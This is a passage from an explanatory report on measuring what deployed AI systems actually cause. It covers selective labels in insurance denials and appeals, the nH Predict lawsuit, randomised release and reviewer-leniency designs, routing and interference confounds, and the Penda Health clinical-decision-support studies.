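*Prediction-Powered Conditional Inference* (2026) gives the same kind of rule for estimates about one type of case, and recommends first running a small pilot to measure the variances.

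Suppose a score costs 1 cent, tracing a case through the ledger costs $4, and the budget is $1,000. About 80% of cases are solved, so the outcomes have a variance of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. If the curve explains a quarter of this, the predictions have a variance of 0.04 and the residuals 0.12. The rule gives

m/n = √(0.01/4) × √(0.12/0.04) = 0.087,

or about 2,800 scores and 243 labels. The margin of error is 4.4 percentage points. Spending the whole $1,000 on 250 labels and ignoring the judge would give a margin of 5.0 points.

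The judge helps only a little here because its scores are weak predictors of which cases get solved. Their correlation with the outcome is 0.5 in this example, which is higher than the correlation between any of the seven dimensions and payment in the matchmaking study. With a correlation of 0.9, the best split would reduce the margin to about 2.4 points. Before building an elaborate calibration, the company should check whether a plain random sample of outcomes would do nearly as well.

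The rule doesn't cover audits of later policies. If the company plans to test four new versions with 200 labels each, those 800 labels will cost $3,200, more than three times the original budget. The company could save money by using the scores to discard weak candidates and auditing only the versions it might launch.

### When labels take months

Frequent retraining makes late audits outdated, just as it does long-running holdouts. If the label is whether a guest books again within 90 days, a company that retrains every four weeks will have released three newer versions before it can finish auditing the first.

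The company can spot some warning signs without new outcomes by comparing the new policy's scores with the range in which it has labels. Isotonic regression extends the curve as a flat line beyond that range, and Landesberg and Narayan advise against reporting a success rate when more than 5% of scores fall outside the range and the curve is flat at its ends. In their programming test, 31% of the deliberately buggy policy's outputs scored below the base policy's tenth percentile. This check would not catch reply C, because its score of 0.64 had appeared before.

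The company can also audit an earlier outcome in a system of record, such as whether the refund arrived within ten days, and use a surrogate index to predict later bookings from it. A false refund promise would show up in the ledger long before it affected bookings. A stronger judge can provide another early check, as long as nobody uses its scores to train or select policies.

In the meantime, the safest course is to optimise less between audits. The company might choose from four drafts instead of 64, make smaller changes to each version, and keep the last version that passed a full audit ready to restore. It should also draw each version's audit sample at launch and store the replies with their scores. When the bookings arrive, it can then calculate that version's residuals and see whether successive rounds of training have widened the gap.

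## What can be learned when outcomes are seen only for some decisions?

An audit can trace a refund reply to its outcome only if the company sent the reply. When Ana rejects a draft, the guest never reads it, so nobody finds out whether it would have solved the problem. If she corrects a draft before sending it, the company learns only how the corrected version did. The observed outcomes are selective because an earlier decision determined which ones the company could observe.

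Edited drafts can corrupt training data if the company credits them with the outcomes of the replies that agents sent. Suppose a model promises a three-day refund in 100 drafts, agents change each promise to ten days, and 90 of the guests don't write again. If the company attaches those outcomes to the drafts, it will count 90 false promises as successes. It should store the draft and the sent reply separately, and mark the draft's outcome as unknown.

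Claims decisions are a harder case because the people whose outcomes are missing may have gone without medical care. An insurer's denial usually goes untested unless somebody appeals.

### The selective-labels problem

Researchers call this the selective-labels problem, where a "label" is the outcome that a model learns to predict. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) traces the term to work on bail by Lakkaraju and colleagues in 2017. A court may want an algorithm to predict which defendants would miss their trial or commit another crime if released, but the records show this only for defendants whom a judge released. Kleinberg and colleagues faced the same problem in 2018, when they asked whether an algorithm could choose whom to release better than judges do.

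Lenders have the same gap, because they never learn whether the applicants they turned down would have repaid. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) points out that child welfare agencies see some outcomes, such as placement in foster care, only for the cases they chose to investigate.

Outcomes for released defendants are not a reliable guide to how detained defendants would have behaved if the judge used information that isn't in the records. Imagine 200 defendants with identical files. The judge detains the 100 who seem agitated in court and releases the 100 who seem calm, 10 of whom miss their trial. An algorithm that uses only the files would estimate a 10% risk for all 200. But if 40% of the agitated defendants would have missed trial, releasing everyone would produce a rate of 25%.

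*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) puts this in symbols. Y* is the outcome that a case would have if the decision-maker let it through, and Z is 1 if that happened and 0 if it didn't. The data contain only

Y = Z × Y*.

A zero in the data can mean either that the case went badly or that it was never tried. A company that fills in blank outcomes with zeros counts every rejected draft as a failure, which makes the reviewers' rejections look correct.

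### Why a reversal rate isn't an error rate

US Medicare Advantage has the best public figures on insurance decisions whose outcomes are seen only in some cases. Its private plans provide Medicare benefits, mostly to people aged 65 and over. They often require prior authorisation, which means the insurer must approve a service in advance. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), from the health-policy research organisation KFF, reports that insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests in 2024, or 7.7% of the total. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of those they reconsidered.

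We can't conclude from the appeals that four in five of all denials were wrong, because people who appeal may have unusually strong cases, or doctors who are willing to do the paperwork. Errors could be far rarer among the denials that nobody appealed, but they could also be common, because the sickest patients may be the least able to appeal.

A smaller example shows how little the appeals establish. An insurer denies 1,000 claims, receives 100 appeals and reverses 80 decisions. Assume for now that every reversal marks an error and every upheld denial was correct. If all 900 unappealed denials were correct, the insurer made 80 errors, a rate of 8%. If all 900 were wrong, it made 980 errors, a rate of 98%. With N denials, A appeals and R reversals, the error rate lies somewhere in the range

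R/N ≤ error rate ≤ (R + N − A)/N.

The appeals data can't narrow this range, however many claims the insurer handles, because the uncertainty comes from the share of denials that nobody tested.

The same formula applies to real data. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, a report from the US Department of Health and Human Services' Office of Inspector General, covers requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities, which provide short-term care after a hospital stay. In June 2024, 19 insurers denied 12% of these requests.

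| | Denials appealed | Reversed on appeal | Possible error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 10% | 80% | 8% to 98% |
| All Medicare Advantage requests, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9.3% to 97.8% |
| Skilled nursing admissions, June 2024 | 18% | 95% | 17.1% to 99.1% |

The Inspector General reasonably concludes that some patients were initially refused necessary care and that the unappealed denials are a concern. The 95% reversal rate on appeal is a good reason to investigate the 82% of denials that were not appealed, but it doesn't show what an investigation would find.

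Even the lower limits depend on counting every reversal as a reviewer error. KFF notes that the original request may have lacked a document that the doctor supplied later. In that case the patient should get the service, but the first reviewer may have decided correctly on the file available. If this explained 20 of the 80 reversals in the invented example, only 60 would be reviewer errors. Upheld denials can also be wrong, particularly when the insurer decides appeals against its own denials.

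Reversal rates also depend on the service and the appeals process. The AHA, which represents American hospitals, reports that insurers in a companion review reversed 36% of appealed denials for long-term care hospitals and 43% for inpatient rehabilitation. According to KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026), the largest Medicare Advantage insurers reversed 67% of appealed denials of standard requests in 2025, compared with 47% in Medicaid managed care. An independent body automatically reviews any denial that a Medicare Advantage plan upholds, which may encourage those plans to reverse weak denials themselves.

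The 2025 figure doesn't show that reversals have fallen since 2024, because it covers fewer insurers, leaves out urgent requests and weights the insurers by enrolment. Insurers also didn't have to publish the number of appeals, so an insurer that reports reversing 0% may have received none. Without the share of denials appealed, nobody can calculate even the wide limits above.

### What a random audit adds

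To narrow the range, the insurer in the example could have doctors re-decide a random sample of 200 of its 900 unappealed denials. Suppose they find that 30 were wrong, or 15%. At that rate, the 900 would include 135 errors. Adding the 80 reversals gives 215 errors among 1,000 denials, or 21.5%, with a margin of error of about 4 percentage points.

With 200 reviews, the audit narrowed the range from 90 points to about 8. The estimate depends on the files being selected at random and the auditors' verdicts being right. If the insurer let staff choose the files, or dropped those with missing records, the 15% figure might not apply to the rest.

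HHS Office of Inspector General's *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022) describes a real audit of this kind. Investigators randomly sampled 250 prior-authorisation denials and 250 payment denials that 15 large insurers had issued in the first week of June 2019. They excluded 70 ineligible cases, and coding experts checked the rest against Medicare's coverage rules. Doctors reviewed the medical records where needed, and a panel of three had to agree before a case counted as medically necessary.

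The audit estimated that 13% of denied prior-authorisation requests and 18% of denied payment requests met Medicare's rules. An earlier review by the same office had found that insurers reversed about 75% of the denials that people appealed in 2014 to 2016. The years and the mix of cases differ, so the comparison isn't exact, but the gap is large. Applying the 75% rate to all 12,273 prior-authorisation denials in the sampled week would have given about 9,200 errors, compared with the audit's estimate of 1,631.

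Advisory Board (2022), a health-care research company, reports that insurers reversed about 3% of the prior-authorisation denials in the audit. Since 13% of the denials were for requests that met the rules, at least three-quarters of these wrong denials must have stood. An insurer that trained a claims model with reversals as the only sign of error would label most of its wrong denials as correct.

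The auditors had to work from records that the insurers supplied, and the standard they used was debatable. Some insurers had required steps that Medicare's rules didn't mention, such as an X-ray before a CT scan, and the auditors couldn't tell whether the regulator would allow this. A later rule requires the plans to follow the same criteria as traditional Medicare for coverage from 2024, so a new audit would have a clearer definition of an error.

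### The lawsuit over nH Predict

A widely repeated claim about an AI system also rests on selective appeals. In November 2023, patients and their families sued UnitedHealth Group, the largest Medicare Advantage insurer, and its subsidiary naviHealth over an algorithm called nH Predict. The tool compares a patient with about six million others and predicts how many days of care the patient should need, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, an article in HEALTH CARE un-covered, an advocacy newsletter critical of insurers.

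The complaint alleges that patients won about 90% of appeals but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Social media posts have reported the 90% as the tool's error rate, but that figure covers only the denials that were appealed. Out of 100,000 denials, there would be 200 appeals and 180 reversals. Because the other 99,800 denials were not appealed, the error rate could be anywhere from 0.18% to 99.98%, even if the allegation is accurate.

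The *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026) helps separate what is known about the tool from what the plaintiffs allege.

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| UnitedHealth has used nH Predict in skilled nursing cases | On the record; UnitedHealth dates its first use to July 2019 |
| naviHealth also used it for inpatient rehabilitation and long-term acute care hospitals | The record before the court indicates that it did not |
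| The tool replaced doctors in coverage decisions | Alleged; UnitedHealth says its medical directors decide, and the court left the question open |
| UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict | The court cites a Senate investigation for this; the timing doesn't show that the tool caused the rise |
| 90% of the denials were wrong | Alleged, on the basis of the few that patients appealed |

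In February 2025, a judge dismissed most of the claims because federal law overrides them, but allowed two contract claims to continue. Those two claims depend on whether UnitedHealth kept its promise that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. In March 2026, the court ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents about how the tool works and whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' judgment, but not its source code or data.

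In its *Scheduling Order* (2026) of 1 September, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota let UnitedHealth amend its answer and gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to name their experts. According to *Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend* (2026), the amendment concerns a legal defence to the claim that members overpaid for their insurance, so it is unrelated to the tool's accuracy. The court had not yet ruled on whether the tool made coverage decisions.

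The Inspector General found that the contractor naviHealth denied 14% of requests for skilled nursing admission, compared with 11% when insurers handled requests themselves, and that insurers reversed 97% of its denials on appeal. Some commentators cite these figures as further evidence, but the figures count requests for admission, whereas the lead plaintiff complains that UnitedHealth stopped paying after about 19 days. Becker's also reports, in *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*, that naviHealth denied 73% of requests for long-term acute care hospitals and 68% for inpatient rehabilitation, again more than insurers or other contractors did. Since naviHealth doesn't use nH Predict in those settings, its staff, rules or mix of cases could explain much of the difference.

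The 2022 audit can't be used to estimate the error rate for the disputed decisions either, because its sample came from the month before UnitedHealth says it started using nH Predict. Auditors would need a random sample of denials in which the tool played a part, including those that nobody appealed.

### Care that nobody requested

In January 2026, Medicare began requiring prior authorisation for selected services in traditional Medicare in six states, under the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model. Six technology companies use AI to help review the requests. Financial Express' *US Medicare is testing AI to review care* reports that, according to officials, licensed clinicians, not the AI, must make any recommendation against payment.

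The first results measure how much care people received. HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) describes a study by Neprash and Barnett, who compared changes in service use in the six states with those elsewhere over the first six months. Epidural steroid injections, a treatment for back pain, fell by 15.0%, and the other services by 19.5%. TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* adds that the researchers saw no significant change in services that didn't yet need authorisation, which supports the view that the new requirement caused the drop.

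Neprash says the study can't yet show whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. An audit of denials would answer only part of that question, because some doctors may have stopped requesting the services, and the audit would miss care that was never requested. Investigators would have to start from patients' medical records. For example, they could sample people with severe back pain in both groups of states and check how they fared.

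The study doesn't isolate the AI's contribution either, since it compares AI-assisted authorisation with no authorisation. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *AI Gatekeepers in Medicare* reports that reviewers in Texas approved about 62% of requests at the first attempt, and that the company there says its AI only automates approvals. If so, the AI can still influence denials by selecting which requests a person has to examine, but the 38% of requests not approved at first isn't its error rate. Medicare's administrators have asked several of the companies for explanations or corrective plans. The published complaints are mostly about delays, technical failures and poor communication, so they don't show how many denials were wrong.

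### Releasing a random share

Unlike an auditor, a support company can send a rejected draft and see what happens. It should do this only where a bad reply would cause little harm. At T-Tech, operators rejected many acceptable drafts because they wanted to soften a sentence or add an emoji, and drafts like these are reasonable ones to test.

Suppose agents at the rental company review 1,000 drafts. They approve 700, reject 200 for style and reject 100 as false or unsafe. The company then holds a lottery that gives each draft rejected for style a 20% chance of being sent unchanged.

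| Agent's verdict | Drafts | Chance of release | Sent | Solved | Estimate for all drafts in the row |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 700 | 100% | 700 | 560 | 560 |
| Rejected for style | 200 | 20% | 40 | 26 | 130 |
| Rejected as false or unsafe | 100 | 0% | 0 | unknown | 0 to 100 |

Each released draft from the style group stands for five, so its outcome counts five times. In general, the company divides each observed outcome Y by that draft's chance of release, π:

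estimated number solved = Σ Yᵢ/πᵢ, over the drafts it sent.

For the first two groups, this gives 560 + 26/0.20 = 690 solved out of 900, or 76.7%. Averaging the replies that were sent would give 586 out of 740, or 79.2%, because approved drafts are overrepresented among them. For all 1,000 drafts, the success rate without any review would be between 69% and 79%. If the company assumes that the false and unsafe drafts would do no better than the style group's 65%, the upper limit falls to 75.5%.

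The method works because the company sets the chances itself. If an agent can quietly block a draft that the lottery selected, the true chance is no longer 20% and the weights are wrong. The sample must also be large enough, since 40 releases measure the style group's success rate only to within about 15 percentage points. The gap between 80% and 65% doesn't prove that style matters, because agents may reject more drafts on difficult tickets.

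The company can find out whether the agents' edits help by randomly sending either the original or the edited version of a draft, just as it can randomise between two acceptable drafts. But an agent who has corrected a refund date should always send the corrected version.

### Reweighting without a lottery

If drafts were not released at random, an analyst can try to estimate each draft's chance of release from past records and weight the released drafts accordingly. When agents sent half of the drafts on a certain kind of ticket, for example, each one sent would count twice. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* gives the two conditions under which this works. Missing at random means that, among cases with the same recorded facts, the decision to release is unrelated to the outcome. Strict overlap means that every kind of case has at least some minimum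 chance of release.

Neither assumption is safe. An agent who has just spoken to the guest may know that the guest's bank account is closed, even though the ticket doesn't mention it. For cases where decision-makers know things that the data don't record, the paper derives a range of possible results instead of a single estimate. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) develops a broader framework for testing algorithms in such cases.

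Overlap fails when agents reject every draft of a certain kind, because no weight can make up for outcomes that don't exist. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard corrections for selection often fail even when the records contain everything the experts knew. They propose substituting the experts' decisions for some of the missing outcomes where the experts are consistent. This may help train a model, but a company can't use it to check its reviewers, because it assumes that reviewers who agree are right.

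### Comparing lenient and strict reviewers

Reviewers differ in how readily they approve, and a company can learn from this if it assigns cases to them at random. Suppose Dana and Omar each receive 10,000 drafts, and the company sends only those they approve.

| | Dana | Omar |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts approved | 9,000 | 8,000 |
| Cases solved by approved drafts | 7,200 | 6,800 |

Because drafts were randomly assigned to reviewers, the two sets should be about equally good. Dana approved 1,000 more drafts than Omar and got 400 more cases solved, so the additional drafts succeeded about 40% of the time, compared with 85% for those Omar approved. The company has therefore estimated how drafts that Omar would reject turn out, without sending any draft that its reviewer rejected.

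The calculation assumes that Dana would approve everything Omar approves and that the two affect customers only by approving or rejecting drafts. If Dana also improves the wording of replies before sending them, her results include the effect of her edits. Even with 20,000 drafts, the estimate has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points, and it doesn't cover drafts that both would reject.

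Lakkaraju and colleagues used differences in leniency to test algorithms, and the company could test an LLM judge in the same way. It would take the 9,000 drafts Dana approved, whose outcomes it knows, and have the judge reject the 1,000 with the lowest scores. That would leave 8,000 approved drafts, as many as Omar approved. If those drafts solved 7,000 cases, compared with 6,800 for Omar's, the judge's extra rejections did better than Omar's stricter standard. The company doesn't need the outcomes of drafts Dana rejected, because the judge only removes drafts from her list.

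An insurer could also compare lenient and strict claims handlers, using later audits of paid claims as the outcome. If most of the extra claims that lenient handlers pay turn out to be valid, the strict handlers are probably denying too many. This comparison requires claims to be assigned to handlers at random, but many departments send the most difficult files to their most experienced staff.

### Where random release is off limits

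A company shouldn't randomly release a reply that it knows is false, skips an identity check or could injure someone. A doctor can't randomly send a drafted message that they think gives dangerous advice, and a court can't release a defendant it considers violent just to collect data. In these cases, they have to rely on audits and on differences between reviewers, or accept a wide range of estimates.

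Random denial is worse still. Medicare Advantage plans must provide the basic benefits that traditional Medicare covers, so a plan that randomly refused eligible requests would break its legal duty and harm patients. Randomly approving requests that reviewers would refuse is less dangerous, but a patient could undergo a procedure she doesn't need, and the plan could pay for something its rules exclude. An insurer would need medical and legal approval before trying this, and should consider it only for low-risk requests on which its reviewers disagree.

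An insurer can safely randomise which of its intended denials get a second review. If it is about to deny 1,000 requests, it could send a random 50 to another doctor before telling the patients. If that doctor finds that 8 meet the rules, the insurer approves them and estimates that about 16% of its intended denials are wrong, with a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. Those eight patients get their care without an appeal, and nobody in the sample is worse off as long as the second review meets the usual deadline.

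## How can a deployer tell what the AI caused, including the errors it prevented?

Suppose the rental company has complete records of how each case ended. It launches an AI agent in September, and the share of guests whose problems get solved rises from 70% in August to 76%. The AI may have caused the rise, but the holiday season also ended, and the finance team began paying refunds faster. To separate these causes, the company has to estimate how the same guests would have fared without the AI, because outcome records only cover what actually happened.

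### Passing hard cases to people

An AI agent's results can improve because it handles fewer difficult cases. Gupta and colleagues point out that Nubank could usually raise its overall satisfaction score by transferring hard cases or frustrated customers to people. The bank also calculates separate scores for the AI and for its staff, but transfers can raise both without making any customer happier.

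Suppose the satisfaction of the rental company's guests depends only on how difficult their problem is, not on who handles it. Of 1,000 guests, 500 have easy problems (90% end up satisfied), 300 have moderate ones (70%) and 200 have hard ones (40%). At first the AI handles the easy and moderate cases. Then the company starts transferring the moderate ones to its staff.

| Satisfied guests | Before | After |
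|---|---|---|
| Served by the AI | 660 of 800 (82.5%) | 450 of 500 (90%) |
| Served by staff | 80 of 200 (40%) | 290 of 500 (58%) |
| All guests | 740 of 1,000 (74%) | 740 of 1,000 (74%) |

The moderate cases lowered the AI's average but are easier than the staff's previous cases, so moving them to the staff raises both averages. If the staff handled these cases better than the AI and satisfied 80% of them, total satisfaction would rise to 77%. That would be a real gain, but the staff would have 300 more conversations to handle.

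Routing also distorts comparisons between AI and people. Nubank's AI agents score about 1 to 10 points below expert staff in four of five uses, and 23.6 points below in the fifth, overdue loans. Because the AI hands over cases when its confidence is low, staff probably get harder ones, and their lead might be larger if both handled the same cases.

The company can avoid the problem by assigning guests to a policy at random and counting all guests under their assigned policy, no matter who finishes the conversation. Statisticians call this an intention-to-treat analysis.

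### Staff who learn and queues that both groups share

Random assignment of guests doesn't isolate the AI's effect if the AI also changes what happens to the guests who don't get it, for example by teaching the staff. Suppose agents solve 70% of cases on their own and 76% with AI suggestions, but after a month of reading the suggestions they solve 74% without them. If the same agents serve both groups, the test will show a gain of 2 points, although the AI has raised the share of cases solved by 6.

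Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, found signs of such learning at Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi. Penda's AI Consult uses GPT-4o to check a clinician's notes during the visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. For clinicians without access, Penda ran the tool in "shadow mode", which recorded the alerts but hid them. The share of visits in which a first check was red fell from 45% to 35% over the study among clinicians who saw the alerts, but stayed at 45% to 50% among the others. One clinician thought that better notes had a "ripple effect on non users of AI", which would make the two groups more alike.

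A shared queue can have the same effect. Borovkov and colleagues randomised customers when they tested T-Tech's copilot, so both groups experienced the same seasons and marketing campaigns. They also checked that the two groups had matched on traffic, escalation rates and operators' time per customer before the test. But escalated chats from both groups went to the same pool of operators.

Suppose guests wait 10 minutes for a person when everyone gets the old policy, and 4 minutes when everyone gets the new one, because it escalates fewer chats. In a test that splits guests evenly, everybody might wait about 7 minutes because both groups share a queue. The test would show no difference between them, although a full launch would save 6 minutes. Statisticians call this interference. It can also hide harm, since a policy that escalates too many chats makes both groups wait longer. Interference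 should affect T-Tech's main measure, operators' active time per customer, less than it would affect waiting time.

### What to randomise

No single design removes every confound, so the company has to decide which ones matter most for its service.

| Design | What it removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Randomise customers | Seasons, company-wide changes and differences in case mix | Learning by staff who serve both groups; shared queues |
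| Randomise staff | Seasons; the need for one person to work both with and without the AI | Copying between colleagues; shared queues; uneven routing of cases |
| Randomise sites | Copying and shared queues, if each site has its own staff and queue | Chance differences between sites, which can be large when there are few |
| Switch the whole operation by time block | Sharing of a queue by two policies at once; seasons, if there are many randomly ordered blocks | Backlogs and learning that carry over into the next block |
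| Stagger the rollout across sites | Changes that affect all sites equally | Local changes that coincide with a launch; sites that were already improving faster; queues shared across sites |

Randomising staff or sites also makes each case less informative, because one person's cases tend to turn out alike. With m cases per person and a correlation of ρ between their outcomes, the company needs more cases by a factor of

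1 + (m − 1)ρ.

With 90 cases per person, even a correlation of 0.0056 gives a factor of 1.5, so 9,000 cases are worth only 6,000 independent ones.

To use time blocks, the rental company could pair up the days over eight weeks and toss a coin to decide which day in each pair gets the new policy. All guests on a given day would share a queue under one policy, so the comparison could show a difference in waiting times. The company should ignore the first few hours of each day, while staff clear the previous day's backlog, and count a returning guest under the policy that handled her first message. It can't prevent staff from carrying what they learn under one policy into days under the other. It would also have only 56 days to compare, even if thousands of guests wrote in.

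In a staggered rollout, sites that don't yet have the AI show what else was changing. Suppose the 70% and 76% in the opening example came from the company's Lisbon office, which got the AI in September. The Dublin office was due to get it in November, and its share of solved cases rose from 69% to 73% over the same weeks. The estimated effect is

(76 − 70) − (73 − 69) = 2 points.

The calculation assumes that Lisbon would otherwise have improved as much as Dublin. If Lisbon also hired ten experienced agents in September, the company would credit the AI with their work. Choosing the launch order at random makes such coincidences less likely, especially with many offices.

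In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 customer-support agents, using the staggered rollout of an AI assistant that suggested replies. Issues resolved per hour, the main measure, rose by 15% on average. Since agents can raise that number just by hurrying, the study also looked at chat length, the share of problems resolved and customer satisfaction scores.

Less experienced and less skilled agents improved in both speed and quality. The most experienced and skilled agents became slightly faster, but their quality fell slightly, which the 15% average doesn't show. Customers were also more polite and asked for a manager less often. Agents who had used the assistant kept some of their gains during its outages, which is further evidence that staff learn from AI.

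The comparison over time accounts for seasonal changes and permanent differences between agents. It is still weaker than a randomised test, because the results depend on early and late adopters having similar trends apart from the assistant's effect. The findings are good evidence that the assistant raised output, but they don't show how many customers would have received wrong answers without it.

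### Errors that didn't happen

WEMU's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes an error that AI Consult apparently prevented. Vyonne Njeri, who treats patients at Penda, thought a four-month-old boy had a cold until AI Consult prompted her to check his heart because his heart rate was high. She heard a whoosh, and a specialist later confirmed a congenital heart defect. Njeri says that without the alert, the boy "would have just gone home."

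She may well be right, but nobody can observe the same visit without the alert. She might have listened to his chest anyway, or another clinician might have found the defect a week later. No single case can prove that the AI prevented an error, but a difference in error rates between comparable groups can. If serious errors occur in 0.9% of cases without the AI and 0.7% with it, the AI prevents about two per 1,000 cases, although nobody can identify which cases those are.

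Counting the alerts that staff act on is a poor substitute, as Penda's shadow mode shows. These are approximate figures for the end of the first study:

| Per 100 visits | Clinicians who saw alerts | Clinicians whose alerts were hidden |
|---|---|---|
| A first check was red | 35 | 45 to 50 |
| A final check was red | 20 | 40 |
| Net reduction during the visit | 15 | 5 to 10 |

A company that counted resolved alerts would credit the AI with 15 visits per 100. That count includes some problems that clinicians would have fixed anyway, since clinicians who saw no alerts also fixed some, and it leaves out problems that clinicians had learned to avoid before any alert appeared. Comparing the final rates accounts for both effects and gives a difference of 20 visits per 100.

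The AI assigns the red signals itself, so even the 20 isn't a count of avoided errors. Independent physicians found diagnostic errors in 46.2% of the visits that ended with a red signal for diagnosis and in 20.5% of those that ended with a green one.

Safety reports help find faults, but they can't supply the count either. Penda's staff filed 12 during the study. In three cases from the group without alerts, including one death, reviewers thought the hidden warnings might have prevented the problem. In three from the group with alerts, also including one death, clinicians could probably have averted or reduced the harm by following the AI's guidance. But staff file a report after something goes wrong or nearly does, so a visit like the boy's, in which the clinician catches the problem in time, may never lead to one.

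### How many cases it takes

Serious errors are rare in a well-run service, so measuring a reduction takes a very large test. For two groups of equal size, a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a fall from p₁ to p₂, each group needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

T-Tech's assessors found critical errors in 0.9% of its final referral agent's conversations. To detect an improvement to 0.7%, the company would need about 31,000 cases per group by the formula, or about 32,000 after a standard correction for comparing whole-number counts. It would expect 288 errors in the group with the 0.9% rate and 224 in the group with the 0.7% rate. At $4 per review, checking all 64,000 cases would cost $256,000. If it randomised staff and the clustering factor was 1.5, it would need 48,000 cases per group.

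Larger effects can be detected with far fewer cases. About 5,200 per group would be enough to detect a halving of the 0.9% rate. The company can also review only the type of case where errors are concentrated. If nearly all serious errors occur in disputed cancellations, which make up a tenth of its cases, the serious error rate in those disputes is about 9%. Detecting a fall to 7% would take about 2,900 reviews per group. The test would last almost as long as one covering all cases, because those disputes take time to arrive, but reviewing would cost about nine-tenths less.

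### Fewer rated errors at Penda

Korom and colleagues set out to measure both errors and patients' recovery. From January to April 2025, Penda randomly gave half the clinicians in each of 15 clinics access to AI Consult. The study covered nearly 40,000 visits and 106 clinicians. A panel of 108 physicians, who did not know which clinicians had the tool, rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits.

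In the main part of the study, the physicians found 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%) in the AI group. Korom and colleagues project that Penda would avoid diagnostic errors in about 22,000 visits a year. This projection is the difference in error rates multiplied by 400,000 annual visits, so the interval for the 16% reduction corresponds to a range of roughly 9,500 to 33,000 visits.

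OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) leads with these reductions. OpenAI funded the study, took part in the analysis and selected the physicians, so independent confirmation would be useful, although the random assignment and blind ratings are strengths.

The AI was also only part of what changed. During the first month, treatment errors were 4% lower in the AI group, a difference consistent with no effect. Penda then made the tool faster and began a campaign of coaching, peer champions and feedback that showed clinicians how their response to red alerts compared with their colleagues'. OpenAI attributes the results to the combination of the model, its fit with clinical work and this campaign. The study therefore estimates the effect of the whole programme, and another clinic that installed only the software shouldn't expect a 13% reduction.

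Better notes may also explain some of the gain. The physicians judged written records, and by the end of the study the typical note had about 600 characters in the AI group and 490 in the other. A clinician who asked the right question but didn't write down the answer could look careless. The largest reduction, 32%, was in history-taking errors, where this problem is most likely. The physicians also reported fewer wrong prescriptions, which is harder to explain by fuller notes alone.

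When GPT-4.1 rated the same kind of records, it found a 22% reduction in treatment errors, compared with the 13% physicians found. Korom and colleagues suggest Goodhart's law as a possible reason, because a language model had also prompted the clinicians to improve their notes. GPT-4.1 may have overstated the benefit by about two-thirds, even though it agreed with physicians more than they agreed with each other.

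The results for patients were much less clear. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. That difference could easily be chance (p = 0.234). Only about 39% of patients answered the follow-up call. Detecting a true difference of that size would take about 24,000 answers per group, more than three times as many as the study collected.

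### The randomised trial that followed

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial at Penda with patients' outcomes as the main measure. The trial randomised 103 clinicians at 16 clinics and enrolled 9,691 patients from April to July 2025. Unlike Penda's earlier campaign, it added no incentives for clinicians to use the tool.

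Researchers who didn't know which group each patient was in phoned patients 3 and 14 days after the visit, and lost touch with fewer than 1%. The trial counted a treatment failure if a patient returned with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety event such as a missed diagnosis or death. Physicians decided which events qualified without knowing who had used the AI. The outcome therefore included some expert judgment, but it was based on what happened to the patient.

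| | 2025 study | 2026 trial |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians' ratings of diagnosis | 16% fewer errors with AI | 1.74 times the odds of an appropriate diagnosis |
| Physicians' ratings of treatment | 13% fewer errors with AI | 1.71 times the odds of an appropriate plan |
| Patients' outcomes | 3.8% not feeling better with AI, 4.3% without | 2.2% treatment failure with AI, 2.0% without |
| Adjusted odds of a bad outcome | | 0.77 times as high with AI (95% interval 0.55 to 1.08) |

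WEMU reports a 23% decrease in treatment failures, but that figure is the reduction in the adjusted odds of failure. The AI group had more failures, 102 compared with 94, and a slightly higher failure rate.

The reversal probably comes from the mix of clinics. One clinic, Zimmerman, supplied 23% of the AI group's patients but only 9% of the control group's, while another, Pipeline, supplied 2% and 13%. An invented example with two clinics shows how this can happen:

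| | Failures without AI | Failures with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 40 of 1,000 (4%) | 90 of 3,000 (3%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 30 of 3,000 (1%) | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) |
| Both | 70 of 4,000 (1.75%) | 98 of 4,000 (2.45%) |

The AI group does better at each clinic but worse overall, because most of its patients come from the clinic where failures are common. In the real trial, the estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured the AI. Adjusting for the clinic was sensible, but a result that changes direction after adjustment is less convincing than one that doesn't. The 2025 study assigned clinicians to groups within each clinic, which protects better against this problem.

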